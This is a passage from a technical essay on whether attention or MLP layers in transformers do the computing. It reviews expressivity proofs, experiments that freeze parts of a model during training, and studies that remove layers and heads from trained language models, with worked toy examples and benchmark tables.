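If the model outputs 1 when $s$ is negative, parity requires the left side to be zero or more and the right side to be negative, which is impossible. With two heads, putting the two fractions over a common denominator multiplies terms from one head by terms from the other, and some of the products depend on both bits. In general, $k$ heads give products that depend on at most $k$ bits, but the parity of $k + 1$ bits depends on all of them.

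Rajaraman and colleagues also show that $2^n$ heads (about a million for 20 bits) are enough for every function of $n$ bits, and that almost all such functions need nearly that many. Most functions of $n$ bits also need exponentially many ordinary logic gates, so this is not a weakness specific to attention. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no fixed one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length, even if it has an MLP.

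### What an MLP can never do

Attention can imitate an MLP if it has enough heads, a constant token to attend to and a suitable mask, but no number of MLP layers can read another position. None of the results above overturns this asymmetry, which counts against the functional claim because it makes attention the more versatile layer.

*Does Transolver really need a Transformer?* (2026) considers networks that model physical systems, where the positions are points in space. It states that MLPs alone can approximate a target only if the output at each point depends only on the input at that point. It also proves that MLPs combined with a fixed mixing of information between positions, which does not depend on the input, can approximate any continuous operator of the kind it considers. This result favours the common account, because the mixing can be as simple as an average if the MLPs do the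 remaining computation.

Efficiency can also favour a division of labour between attention and MLP layers. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyses transformers with both types of layer, including cases where attention does not deliver the right information. A softmax head can efficiently retrieve the token with the highest score. Retrieving the token with the second-highest score, for example, requires a number of MLP parameters that grows exponentially with sequence length.

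They also compared one attention layer with two on the task of measuring how close any two vectors in a sequence come to pointing in opposite directions. With two layers, each token can first find its own most opposite partner, and the second layer can then pick the best pair. With one layer, the MLP has to make up for the missing comparisons. For 82 tokens and one head with six dimensions, a tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the lower bound on the one-layer model's parameters by a billion, while the upper bound for the two-layer model grows only tenfold. An MLP can in principle compare whatever attention has packed into one vector, but unpacking it may take far more parameters than letting attention make the comparison.

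### Why possibility proofs say little about trained models

The proofs place the same abilities in different parts of the network. Hu and colleagues let attention do nearly everything, while the work on Transolver reduces attention to fixed mixing and leaves the rest to MLPs. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) puts the differences between models into the embedding. It proves that an attention-only transformer with random weights can, with probability 1, reproduce any attention-only transformer of a given size, given a suitable embedding. For a target with 12 layers of 12 heads, the paper's construction needs an embedding with trillions of dimensions, and any construction that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs at least about three million.

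These results are all true, so none of them shows which part does the computing in a particular model. A trained model has both types of layer and a limited number of heads and dimensions, so it would gain little from using 49,152 heads for something its MLP can do with two matrix multiplications. Training may also never find the weights these results require, as with Yun and colleagues' proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that universality theorems guarantee nothing about longer texts or inputs outside the range they cover.

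Small experiments show that training can produce computation inside attention when a model has no MLPs. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) reports on models that see examples of a polynomial in their input and have to predict its value at a new point. Attention-only models did slightly worse than models with MLPs, but they still performed well and improved with size. Linear attention, which has no softmax or other nonlinearity, was not enough. Other experiments freeze one part of a model during training, which also forces the remaining parts to take over.

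Nichani and colleagues' models are more informative because they had both attention and MLP layers and could store facts in either. They also proved that a simplified model with a single linear attention head and no MLP learns all the facts by gradient descent. Partway through training, this model's answers fit the relation but don't depend on the subject, so it might answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of some other country. But the task is artificial, and the models have only one transformer block. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far larger models store facts in the same way, and whether a particular fact could be located in the attention matrices or in the MLP.

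## Training models with one part frozen

One way to find out which part of a transformer has to learn is to freeze that part at its random starting values and train the rest. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, did this for attention and MLP layers in turn, which gives the direct comparison that the founding papers lacked. (Yihe Dong, the first author, also led the 2021 work on collapse in pure attention networks.)

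### Four models

All four models use the architecture of Llama, a family of language models from Meta.

- In the standard model, every part trains.
- In Frozen-MLP, the matrices of the MLP layers keep their random starting values.
- In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep theirs. The value matrices, the MLPs and the embeddings still train.
- MixiT (short for Mixing Transformer) has no queries or keys. A random table fixes how strongly each position reads from each other position, and the table stays the same for every text. The weights sum to one, as in ordinary attention, though some are negative. Everything else trains, including the value matrices.

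MixiT comes close to a literal version of the functional claim. Its attention layers apply only linear maps, so the MLPs have to do almost all the nonlinear computation. Its attention routes are also fixed in advance, which the claim doesn't require.

The retrieval task gives the model a list of key-value pairs, such as "17 a 52 b 8 c", followed by one of the keys. If that key is "52", the correct output is "b". In the memorisation task, the model has to learn 262,144 random associations, each from a pair of numbers to a third number, so there is no rule to discover. Log perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

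| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Memorisation accuracy | Bits stored per trainable parameter | Log perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 2.98 | 2.78 |
| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 19% | 1.13 | not reported |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 69% | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 67% | 2.18 | 3.73 |

One sentence in the paper gives the 1.13 bits per parameter as the result for Frozen-QK, but the results table lists that figure for Frozen-MLP, and the arithmetic is consistent with the table. At 9 bits per association, 19% of the 262,144 associations is about 448,000 bits, or about 1.1 bits for each of Frozen-MLP's 394,880 trainable parameters.

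### What the results say about each layer

Retrieval needs attention that responds to the text. MixiT mostly fails at the task and does poorly even with 20 pairs. Frozen-MLP solves it perfectly, so its MLPs do not have to learn anything for it. Frozen-QK nearly matches the standard model on the main result, but its accuracy drops when the lists contain up to 40 pairs.

The memorisation results are evidence that the MLPs matter more, but weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Freezing the MLPs lowers accuracy by 81 percentage points, but it also removes half of the trainable parameters. Freezing the queries and keys lowers accuracy by 31 points and removes only 8% of the trainable parameters, so the loss per frozen parameter is more than twice as large. The standard model also reached 100% accuracy, so it might have stored more than 2.98 bits per parameter if there had been more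 to learn.

Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs collaborate in storing knowledge. Trained queries and keys help surprisingly much here, given that the input is just two numbers and leaves little to route. Perhaps trained attention weights vary with the two numbers in a way that makes the pairs easier for the MLP to tell apart, but the experiment cannot show whether this happens.

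The value matrices train in all four models, which complicates the result further. Nichani and colleagues showed that these matrices can store facts too, so some of what MixiT and Frozen-QK memorise may be stored in their attention layers.

Fixed random mixing was enough on several other tasks. With settings tuned for each task, MixiT added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, against 98.58% for the standard model. It judged whether parentheses balance about as well (96.17% against 95.80%) and was slightly better at telling positive from negative Yelp reviews (92.56% against 90.55%). Dong and colleagues infer that a review's sentiment is mostly clear from its words taken together, so the model does not need to find any particular word.

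MixiT can need many heads for this. In one comparison on parentheses, accuracy rose from about 78% with 4 heads to 92% with 256. Each head adds another random mixture of the positions, which gives the MLPs more mixtures to use. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested a simpler, two-layer model whose attention just adds up all the preceding positions. It reached only 26% on ten-digit addition.

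When predicting text from Wikipedia articles, the standard model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, compared with 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. On educational web pages, Frozen-QK comes even closer to the standard model, with a log perplexity of 3.16 against 3.05, while MixiT scores 4.08. So a model can predict text fairly well without training its query and key matrices, but it does much worse if its attention ignores the text.

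The missing figure for Frozen-MLP would have shown how much ordinary language modelling depends on training the MLPs. This matters more for the functional claim than results on lists of random numbers.

### Why Frozen-QK can still attend by content

A head with random query and key matrices can find the right token because an attention score also depends on the vectors at the two positions. In Frozen-QK the matrices never change, but training still updates the embeddings and earlier layers that produce those vectors. These can learn to produce vectors that give the right scores with those particular random matrices.

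Suppose the head in the "hot dog" model reads two slots containing the numbers $a$ and $b$, and its frozen weights happen to make the query $0.6a - 0.8b$ and the key $0.8a + 0.6b$. Training can give "dog" the values $(0.6, -0.8)$ in these slots, so its query is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ and its key is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. It can give "hot" the values $(0.88, 0.66)$, so its key is $0.704 + 0.396 = 1.1$. At "dog", the scores are then 1.1 for "hot" and 0 for "dog", the same as with the original weights, and the head attends to "hot" with weight 0.75. In MixiT, no change to the embeddings could affect the attention weights.

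Dong and colleagues found that Frozen-QK uses this freedom to form an induction head, which solves the retrieval task in two steps. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector at "b" now includes the fact that "52" came before it. A head in the second layer then attends from the final "52" to the position whose preceding token was also "52", and retrieves "b".

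They also prove that one layer of attention with frozen random queries and keys, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, provided each output depends only on the text so far. They argue that MixiT lacks this ability because its mixing is linear, but they overlook the MLPs that follow the mixing. The work on Transolver shows that MLPs combined with a fixed mixing can approximate a wide class of functions. MixiT therefore probably fails at retrieval because a model of this size can't learn it from the data, not because it is strictly impossible.

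### Frequent word pairs and information from the context

Freezing a layer shows what a model can do without training that layer. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, instead studied what attention and MLP layers each learn when both are trained. In their example, "John gave a book to", the next word could be "the", which often follows "to", so a model can predict it from the last word alone. If Mary appears earlier in the text, "Mary" may be a better prediction, but the model has to use the earlier text to make it.

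They turned this into an artificial task. Each sequence contains a trigger token several times. Half the time, the token after the trigger is a target token that differs from one sequence to the next. The other half of the time, it is a "noise" token that is always the same. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what follows. It can learn the noise token as a fixed association, but it can find the target only in the sequence itself.

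The fully trained two-layer model predicted the noise token with a probability of about one half, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the target and ignore the noise token, even though both follow the trigger equally often. The second MLP held the association between the trigger and the noise token.

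They explain this by what happens at the start of training. The MLP at the last position reads the trigger directly, so every example pushes its weights towards the same association. Attention initially spreads its weight evenly over the sequence, so its value matrix receives the trigger's signal mixed with those of the other tokens. In a simplified model with a linear layer in place of the MLP, they prove that this layer can learn the association after one training step on relatively few examples. The value matrix needs a number of examples proportional to the vocabulary size. Once the MLP has learned to predict the noise token, training adjusts the queries and keys so that attention shifts towards the target.

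In a model without MLPs, the value matrix learns both, and stores the noise association in a single, removable direction. So attention can store such associations, but when the model has an MLP, the MLP stores them instead because it learns them faster.

This is good evidence for a division of labour, but a different one from that in the functional claim. Chen and colleagues define reasoning as a prediction that depends on several tokens, and a distributional association as one that depends only on the last token. The architecture already guarantees that only attention can handle reasoning in this sense. Their finding is that the MLP, not attention, handles distributional associations. Their task also doesn't require the MLP to compute anything from the information attention brings, so it cannot show which layer would do that.

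Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. It learned to predict "the" after "to" within its first 1,000 training steps, but began to prefer the correct name only after about 2,000. They then simplified some of its MLP matrices by keeping only their strongest directions, a technique from Sharma and colleagues. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. This supports the idea that MLPs favour common words. The fact about Madrid also survived the loss of much of the MLP matrices, which fits less well with the idea that facts are stored in MLPs.

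The benefit was less consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same treatment raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, the usual setting, it slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models tested.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports a different division of labour on a task where the model memorises whole sequences. Attention heads learn to identify which sequence the model is reading and represent it in a position-independent form that a linear readout can decode. The MLP turns this into features that predict the next token. The paper describes attention as conveying information to the MLP, which stores the memories. But if no linear readout could have identified the sequence from the heads' input vectors, then the heads also performed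 some computation.

### Training neither layer

Zhong and Andreas went further than Dong and colleagues by freezing every attention and MLP layer at random values and training only the embeddings and the final output matrix. Two-layer models with a width of 1,024 still reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, retrieval, ten-digit addition and balancing parentheses. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, reached only 53% on ten-digit addition, even though all its parts were trained.

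Zhong and Andreas attribute this to the size of the network. A wide random network computes many functions in different combinations of directions, and some small combination happens to compute roughly what the task needs. Training the embeddings steers the inputs into those directions. The random models also showed attention patterns like those of induction heads. Models with a width of 16 had far fewer directions available, and their accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%.

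Random models did poorly on tasks that need many directions at once. On the memorisation task, a random model of width 128 learned 4.53% of the associations, while a fully trained one learned 80.54%. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained model of width 32. The random model's own stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

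Adding layers did not help random models either. When Dong and colleagues repeated the addition task, random models fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight, while MixiT stayed at 100%. They found that the vectors at different positions became more alike as they added layers, and they attribute the drop to this collapse. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) also reports that a frozen random transformer with six layers never got beyond chance on a task based on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a simple rule updates. That transformer learned something about copying and addition, but less than trained networks did.

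The successes matter more than the failures for the functional claim. The frozen layers in these models learned nothing, but the attention heads still selected tokens and the MLPs still applied a nonlinear function. The rest of the model can learn to use what a frozen part computes. Frozen-MLP's perfect retrieval therefore shows that its MLPs did not need training, but it does not show whether the model relied on what they computed.

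### Replacing MLPs with memory inside attention

*Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* goes further, replacing the MLP layers with learned keys and values inside attention. The large version of this "all-attention" network has 2,048 of these vectors in each of its 36 layers.

When predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, the network scored 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters. A transformer with ordinary MLPs and the same method for adjusting how far back each head can look needed 209 million parameters to match that score. When both models were smaller and equal in size, the network scored 1.01 and the transformer 1.02. On Wikipedia text split into words, the network had a perplexity of 20.6, compared with 24.0 for a Transformer-XL of similar size, but the best larger model at the time reached 18.3.

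Without the learned vectors, the network is a transformer with no MLPs, and it performed poorly. So language modelling seems to need something like an MLP, but it can be part of attention.

Keeping the two functions apart made the network worse. It did less well when each head used separate softmaxes for the text and the learned vectors, and it did badly when half the heads could attend only to the text and the other half only to the learned vectors. In the best version, the text and the learned vectors share one softmax, so the weight a head gives the learned vectors depends on how well the text matches. A strict division between moving and computing would rule out this dependence.

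### What freezing can and cannot show

A part may seem unnecessary because ordinary training makes poor use of it. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) studies transformers that learn to classify long sequences from labels alone. Freezing all attention weights at random values made little difference on any task except Pathfinder, where the model must judge whether a line connects two points in an image. It even improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Freezing the MLPs as well usually made the results worse. The paper concludes that attention learns little from labels alone in these settings, which doesn't mean that attention has nothing to contribute.

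The results also depend on the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares a transformer with MLP-Mixer. Like MixiT, MLP-Mixer combines positions in the same way for every input, but it learns how to combine them. It learned a task based on linear maps about ten times as fast as the transformer. It did worse than the transformer on cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the same local pattern separately for each position.

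Dong and colleagues chose tasks that mostly call for either retrieval or memorisation, and they leave reasoning that mixes the two for later work. Their language models were small, with at most 12 layers and a width of 1,024. A large model with all its parts trained at once need not divide the work in the same way. Frozen-QK's embeddings and MLPs had to adapt to random queries and keys, whereas the trained queries and keys in an ordinary model could do some of that work.

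## Removing attention or MLP layers from trained models

When part of a model is frozen during training, the other parts can adapt to it, but they can't adapt when layers are removed after training because their weights stay fixed. Removing layers requires no training, so it also works on much larger models. Most researchers do this to reduce the computation needed to run a model, and removing attention is appealing because the computation it requires grows with the length of the text. But their results also show how much a trained model depends on each type of layer.

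Removing attention layers usually harms a model much less than removing the same number of MLP layers. This is weaker support for the common account than it seems, because MLP layers are larger than attention layers and many of the benchmarks in these studies rely little on attention.

### How to remove a layer

To remove a layer, we skip the step that adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream reaches the next layer unchanged. Removing either layer from the "hot dog" model leaves *food* at 0. As with patching, we can't tell from this failure whether the missing layer moved information or computed something.

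The experimenter also has to choose which layers to remove, and one option is to choose by position. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, prepared their models for layer removal by randomly skipping layers during training. They found that removing every other layer was hard to improve on, and that removing several in a row was harmful.

Alternatively, one can remove the layers that change the residual stream least, as Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) did in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, apply this idea to attention and MLP layers separately. They give each layer the score

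$$S = 1 - \cos(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the stream before the layer and $y$ is the stream after the layer has added its output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, so a score near zero means that the layer changed little. They average the score over sample texts and remove the layers with the lowest scores.

In the toy model, the attention layer changes the vector at "dog" from $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 1.5, 0)$, which gives a score of 0.45. The MLP then changes it to $(0, 1, 1.5, 2)$, which gives a score of 0.33. The rule would therefore remove the MLP first, even though the model needs both layers. The score measures how far a layer rotates the vector, which is only a rough guide to how much the model needs the layer.

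After removing the layers, researchers test the model on benchmarks or measure its perplexity on ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as it would be if 10 tokens were equally likely.

### Removing equal numbers of layers

In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin and colleagues (2024) removed attention and MLP layers from Llama 2 models and found that dropping the deeper attention layers did little harm. Llama 2 13B lost 1.8% of its average performance on a standard collection of benchmarks when a third of its attention layers were removed. The abstract of a workshop version of the paper gives 0.9%, so the loss is small but its exact size is uncertain.

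He et al. removed either attention layers or the same number of MLP layers from several models, and removing MLP layers lowered accuracy much more. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy with all layers | Layers removed | If attention layers | If MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 68.2 | 4 | 68.5 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.2 | 8 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
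| Mistral 7B | 70.3 | 4 | 69.9 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.3 | 8 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9 | 8 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9 | 16 | 73.8 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9 | 32 | 73.8 | 55.7 |

Llama 2 70B performs almost as well with 32 of its 80 attention layers removed. When He and colleagues ranked attention and MLP layers together by score, the lowest-scoring layers were all attention layers. In Llama 2 13B, about 18 of the 40 attention layers were removed before the first MLP layer.

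Removing too many attention layers does hurt performance, and smaller models seem to reach that point sooner. Llama 3 8B has 32 attention layers. Its average on four benchmarks fell only from 67.6 to 65.8 with 12 of them removed, but it fell to 55.4 with 16 removed and 38.6 with 20 removed. Llama 3 70B, which has 80 attention layers, scored 75.1 with all of them, 75.2 with 32 removed and 71.0 with 48 removed.

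In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), the journal version of their study, He and colleagues report that removing MLP layers severely impairs a model's ability to distinguish between tokens. This resembles Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas's result that MLPs slow the collapse of all positions towards the same vector. If losing that effect explains the damage, MLPs matter partly because they keep the positions different from each other, which is not what people usually mean when they say that MLPs compute. In September 2024, the group released versions of the models with layers removed, so others can test them, according to its project page, *LLM Drop* (2026).

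Other studies compare attention heads with whole MLP layers, which are even harder to match. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) cites an earlier finding that about 70% of attention heads and 20% of MLP layers can be removed with little effect on a model's performance. In *ElastiFormer* (2024), Gemma 2 2B's predictions on mathematics and programming problems got worse faster when MLP layers were skipped than when attention heads were removed. A head is only a fraction of an attention layer, so one would expect it to matter less than a whole MLP layer.

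### Comparing cost per parameter

Let $d$ be the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In a classic attention layer, the query, key, value and output matrices each have $d^2$ entries across all heads, for a total of $4d^2$. A classic MLP layer has $4d$ neurons, so each of its two matrices has $4d^2$ entries, for a total of $8d^2$. (Llama models use a gated MLP with three matrices, but in Llama 2 13B these are narrower, so the total is still about $8d^2$.) Removing one MLP layer therefore removes about twice as many parameters as removing one attention layer.

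A fairer comparison in Llama 2 13B is between removing 16 attention layers and removing 8 MLP layers, because each group has about $64d^2$ parameters, or 1.7 billion with $d = 5{,}120$. In He and colleagues' results, removing the attention layers lowers the average by 2.1 points, from 68.2 to 66.1, while removing the MLP layers lowers it by 6.3 points, to 61.9. The drop from removing MLP layers is therefore six times as large per layer as the drop from removing attention layers, but three times as large per parameter.

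In Llama 2 70B, the gap disappears, and neither type of layer is clearly more harmful to remove when the number of parameters removed is the same. Groups of eight heads share their keys and values, which makes the attention layers smaller, and the MLPs are wider. An MLP layer has about 4.7 times as many parameters as an attention layer, so 8 MLP layers are about as large as 37 attention layers. Removing 8 MLP layers lowers performance by 1.4 points. Removing 32 attention layers lowers it by 0.1 points and removing 40 lowers it by 2.4, so the drop from removing 37 is probably in between.

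In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of removing the same number of parameters from Gemma 3 4B, about an eighth of the model. They removed either 4 complete blocks or 23 of the 34 attention layers. The intact model averaged 64.8% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Without the 4 blocks, it averaged 58.9%. Without the 23 attention layers, it averaged 33.1%, which is close to guessing, and its perplexity rose from 10 to 2.5 million.

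This shows that removing a few attention layers does little harm to a model partly because each layer is small. It doesn't show that attention parameters generally matter more. To remove so many parameters from attention alone, Sok and colleagues had to take out two thirds of the attention layers, including those their method ranked as most important. They also compared attention with whole blocks, not with MLP layers alone.

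### What breaks at each depth

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) deleted one transformer block at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other block raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

Lad and colleagues also deleted whole blocks one at a time, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped neighbouring blocks. On a million tokens of text, the altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original models' next-token prediction accuracy, but removing or moving the first block was catastrophic. They suggest that the first block works more like an extension of the embedding than an ordinary block. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in a block run in parallel, so the first MLP receives information only from the current token.

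The first attention layer matters, not just the first MLP. *First Attentions Last* (2025) removed single attention layers from Llama 2 7B and two larger models. Removing the first one always did more damage than removing a later one, up to 7.9 times as much in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3.2 11B Vision, perplexity was 34.4 without the first attention layer and 25.1 without a later one.

Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages. The early blocks combine the tokens of a word or name, and the next ones build features from the context. From about halfway, the model turns these features into predictions for the next token, and the last few blocks adjust how confident the predictions are.

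Several of their measurements suggest that attention dominates in early layers and MLPs dominate in late ones. Attention outputs are largest relative to MLP outputs in the first few blocks, where heads also attend mainly to nearby tokens. One head in an early block of Pythia 2.8B attends from the last token of a long word to the word's first token. MLP outputs are largest near the end of the model. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the final blocks, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens are more common than those that raise it.

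Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and the boundaries between the stages are fuzzy. A large output is also not necessarily important. But Lad and colleagues cite training experiments that support the same pattern. Press, Smith and Levy trained transformers with the layers in different orders, and the better models tended to have more of their attention layers near the input and more of their MLP layers near the output.

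Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested more directly when a model needs information from other positions. They used four models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each with 32 blocks. In one experiment, they gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at a chosen block, replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. If they did this early enough, the model answered "Paris". In the last third of the model, the replacement had no effect, and the model answered "Rome". By then, the later positions had apparently received the necessary information from "Italy".

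They then changed the vectors at all the earlier positions but not the current one. In one version, they froze the earlier vectors from some block on, so later attention layers could still read them but the model processed them no further. On the capitals questions, all three models they tested did about as well as before if freezing began halfway up. In another version, they replaced the earlier vectors with noise at one block, and the models coped only when that block was in about the last 30%.

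Finally, they skipped every attention layer from some block on, leaving the MLPs in place. For the capitals, this had little effect when the skipping began in the upper blocks, much like the noise. So the models gather information for this task in the lower blocks and complete it with little or no further attention.

Removing attention from the upper blocks breaks single-digit arithmetic, such as "1+2+3=", but not the recall of a capital. Llemma, a Llama-type model trained for mathematics, fell to chance accuracy in all cases when it skipped attention in its upper blocks, and it tolerated noise only in the last tenth of its blocks. Freezing the earlier positions halfway up did no harm. The upper blocks evidently still use information from the digits' positions, even though those positions need no further processing.

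This evidence is mostly about attention or whole blocks, with less on what MLP layers do at each depth. He et al. found that deeper MLP layers also tend to have low scores, except for the last ones. Lad et al. cite model-editing studies that link factual recall to MLPs in the early and middle blocks. Sok et al. kept the last block intact in all their experiments because earlier work had found that removing its MLP can be catastrophic.

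### How the result depends on the task

The results of He and colleagues are almost the opposite of what we would expect if MLPs store facts and attention moves information. On that view, removing MLPs should lower scores on tests of knowledge, and removing attention should lower scores on tests of reading.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many academic subjects, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing 16 MLP layers from Llama 2 70B raised its MMLU score slightly, from 68.5 to 69.1, but lowered its BoolQ score from 83.8 to 53.6, little better than random guessing. In the matched comparison on Llama 2 13B, removing 8 MLP layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.6 points and the BoolQ score by 17.3, while removing 16 attention layers lowered MMLU by 6.9 points and BoolQ by only 1.5.

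One possible explanation is that the removed MLP layers were not the ones that store the facts. He et al. removed layers that change the residual stream little, which are mostly later in the model, while the editing studies place factual recall earlier. A multiple-choice question also requires the model to connect the right answer with its letter, which may depend on attention in the later blocks. This is consistent with the results for Llama 3 8B, which lost 27 points on MMLU without half of its attention layers, but only 5 on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to.

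None of this refutes the common account, since most benchmarks need both knowledge and reading. But the average across benchmarks depends heavily on which ones the researchers include. In the matched comparison on Llama 2 13B, BoolQ alone accounts for almost half of the gap between removing attention and removing MLPs.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results on longer texts are also mixed. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given paragraph, Llama 2 7B matched its original score only when it skipped attention in at most about its last five blocks. Mistral 7B and Yi 6B never fully matched theirs. On summarising news articles, Yi 6B still performed well when it skipped attention near the top, but the other two models did not.

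Tasks that require the model to write out a solution are more sensitive still. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test, after layers were deleted. The study therefore used two multiple-choice tests to measure the effect of removing each block. These tests are a sensible choice for comparing blocks, but they don't measure the abilities that suffered most.

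Sok and colleagues provide the clearest case by removing individual attention heads. Many heads in the deeper blocks attend almost entirely to the first token, which has no content of its own, so attending to it has much the same effect as turning the head off. Removing any one of these heads barely changes a model's MMLU score. Sok and colleagues then removed one-eighth of all heads, choosing those that attended most to the first token. The table shows the results in percent, with the average for eight multiple-choice benchmarks in the second column.

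| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, intact | 64.8 | 39.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, heads removed | 64.1 | 26.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, intact | 67.3 | 49.1 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, heads removed | 66.9 | 44.5 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, intact | 64.9 | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, heads removed | 64.3 | 31.7 | 54.3 |

Removing the heads barely changes multiple-choice scores in any of the three models, but it cuts the GSM8K score of Qwen3 4B, the best of them at mathematics, by nearly two thirds. It also lowers Gemma 3 4B's score for summarising long government reports from 0.270 to 0.140.

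Sok and colleagues selected the heads by how they behaved on MMLU questions. Some of the heads may have been inactive there because the questions didn't require them, but active when the model worked through a mathematics problem. Alternatively, removing the heads may make every prediction slightly worse, and the errors add up over a long solution. Sok and colleagues found that the heads' attention patterns stayed roughly the same on different inputs, which favours the second explanation, but they call this observation preliminary. Under either explanation, the multiple-choice scores were not evidence that the heads did nothing.

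Perplexity and benchmark scores can also diverge. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the blocks from Llama 3.1 8B, starting near the top, its perplexity rose from 8 to about 1,200. That makes the model nearly useless for writing text, but it still scored 52% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

### Self-repair

A model can also do well without a layer because other layers take over. Suppose the "hot dog" model has a second, later MLP. Its only neuron adds *dog* and *hot-so-far*, subtracts 2 and the value in the *food* slot, then applies ReLU. Like the first MLP, it writes four times its activation into *food*.

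In the intact model, the first MLP has already set *food* to 2, so the second neuron gets $1 + 1.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$ and writes nothing. If the first MLP is missing, *food* is still 0, so the second neuron gets 0.5 and writes 2. The output is the same in both cases, so ablating either MLP alone would suggest that it does nothing, even though the first one alone sets *food* in the intact model. Only removing both reveals that the model needs at least one of them.

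McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this self-repair the hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Lad and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language models contain parallel paths to the same result, which could explain why deleting a block from the middle of a model has so little effect. Lad and colleagues did not test for self-repair, but they suspect that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia partly because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages such redundancy.

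Self-repair could also explain why performance often drops suddenly as more layers are removed. Llama 3 8B lost less than 2 points with 12 of its attention layers removed, but 12 points with 16 removed. If several layers can do the same job, removing the first few has little effect, and performance falls sharply once the last of them is gone. The same pattern would appear if the first 12 layers removed did very little and the next 4 did a lot, so it doesn't prove self-repair.

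Other layers can compensate when either type of layer is removed, but the architecture limits which layer can replace which. An MLP cannot fetch information from another position, so it can make up for a missing attention layer only if another attention layer has already brought in the information. This is easier late in a model, because many attention layers have already run by then.

### Small changes to the residual stream

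The low scores of attention layers may be a poor measure of what the layers have learned. He et al. tracked the scores during the training of MAP-Neo-7B, whose developers released copies from many stages. Attention layers scored lower than MLP layers at every stage. The MLP layers' scores rose gradually during training, while the attention layers' scores changed much more slowly.

In their 2026 version, He and colleagues report that attention layers look redundant even in models with random weights. Since these models are untrained, the redundancy must come from the architecture or from how the weights are initialized, rather than from a learned split in which the MLPs do the computing. He and colleagues name one cause as the small size of attention outputs compared with the residual stream. Averaging alone can make these outputs small. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 unrelated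 vectors of length 1, their average has a length of about 0.1.

A small output can still be essential. If the "hot dog" model's head wrote 0.15 into *hot-so-far* instead of 1.5, the head's score would fall from 0.45 to about 0.01, and the rule would pick it for removal. But if the MLP's weight on that slot were ten times as large, its neuron would still get 0.5 and fill the *food* slot exactly as before.

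## Early circuit studies and the MLPs they left out

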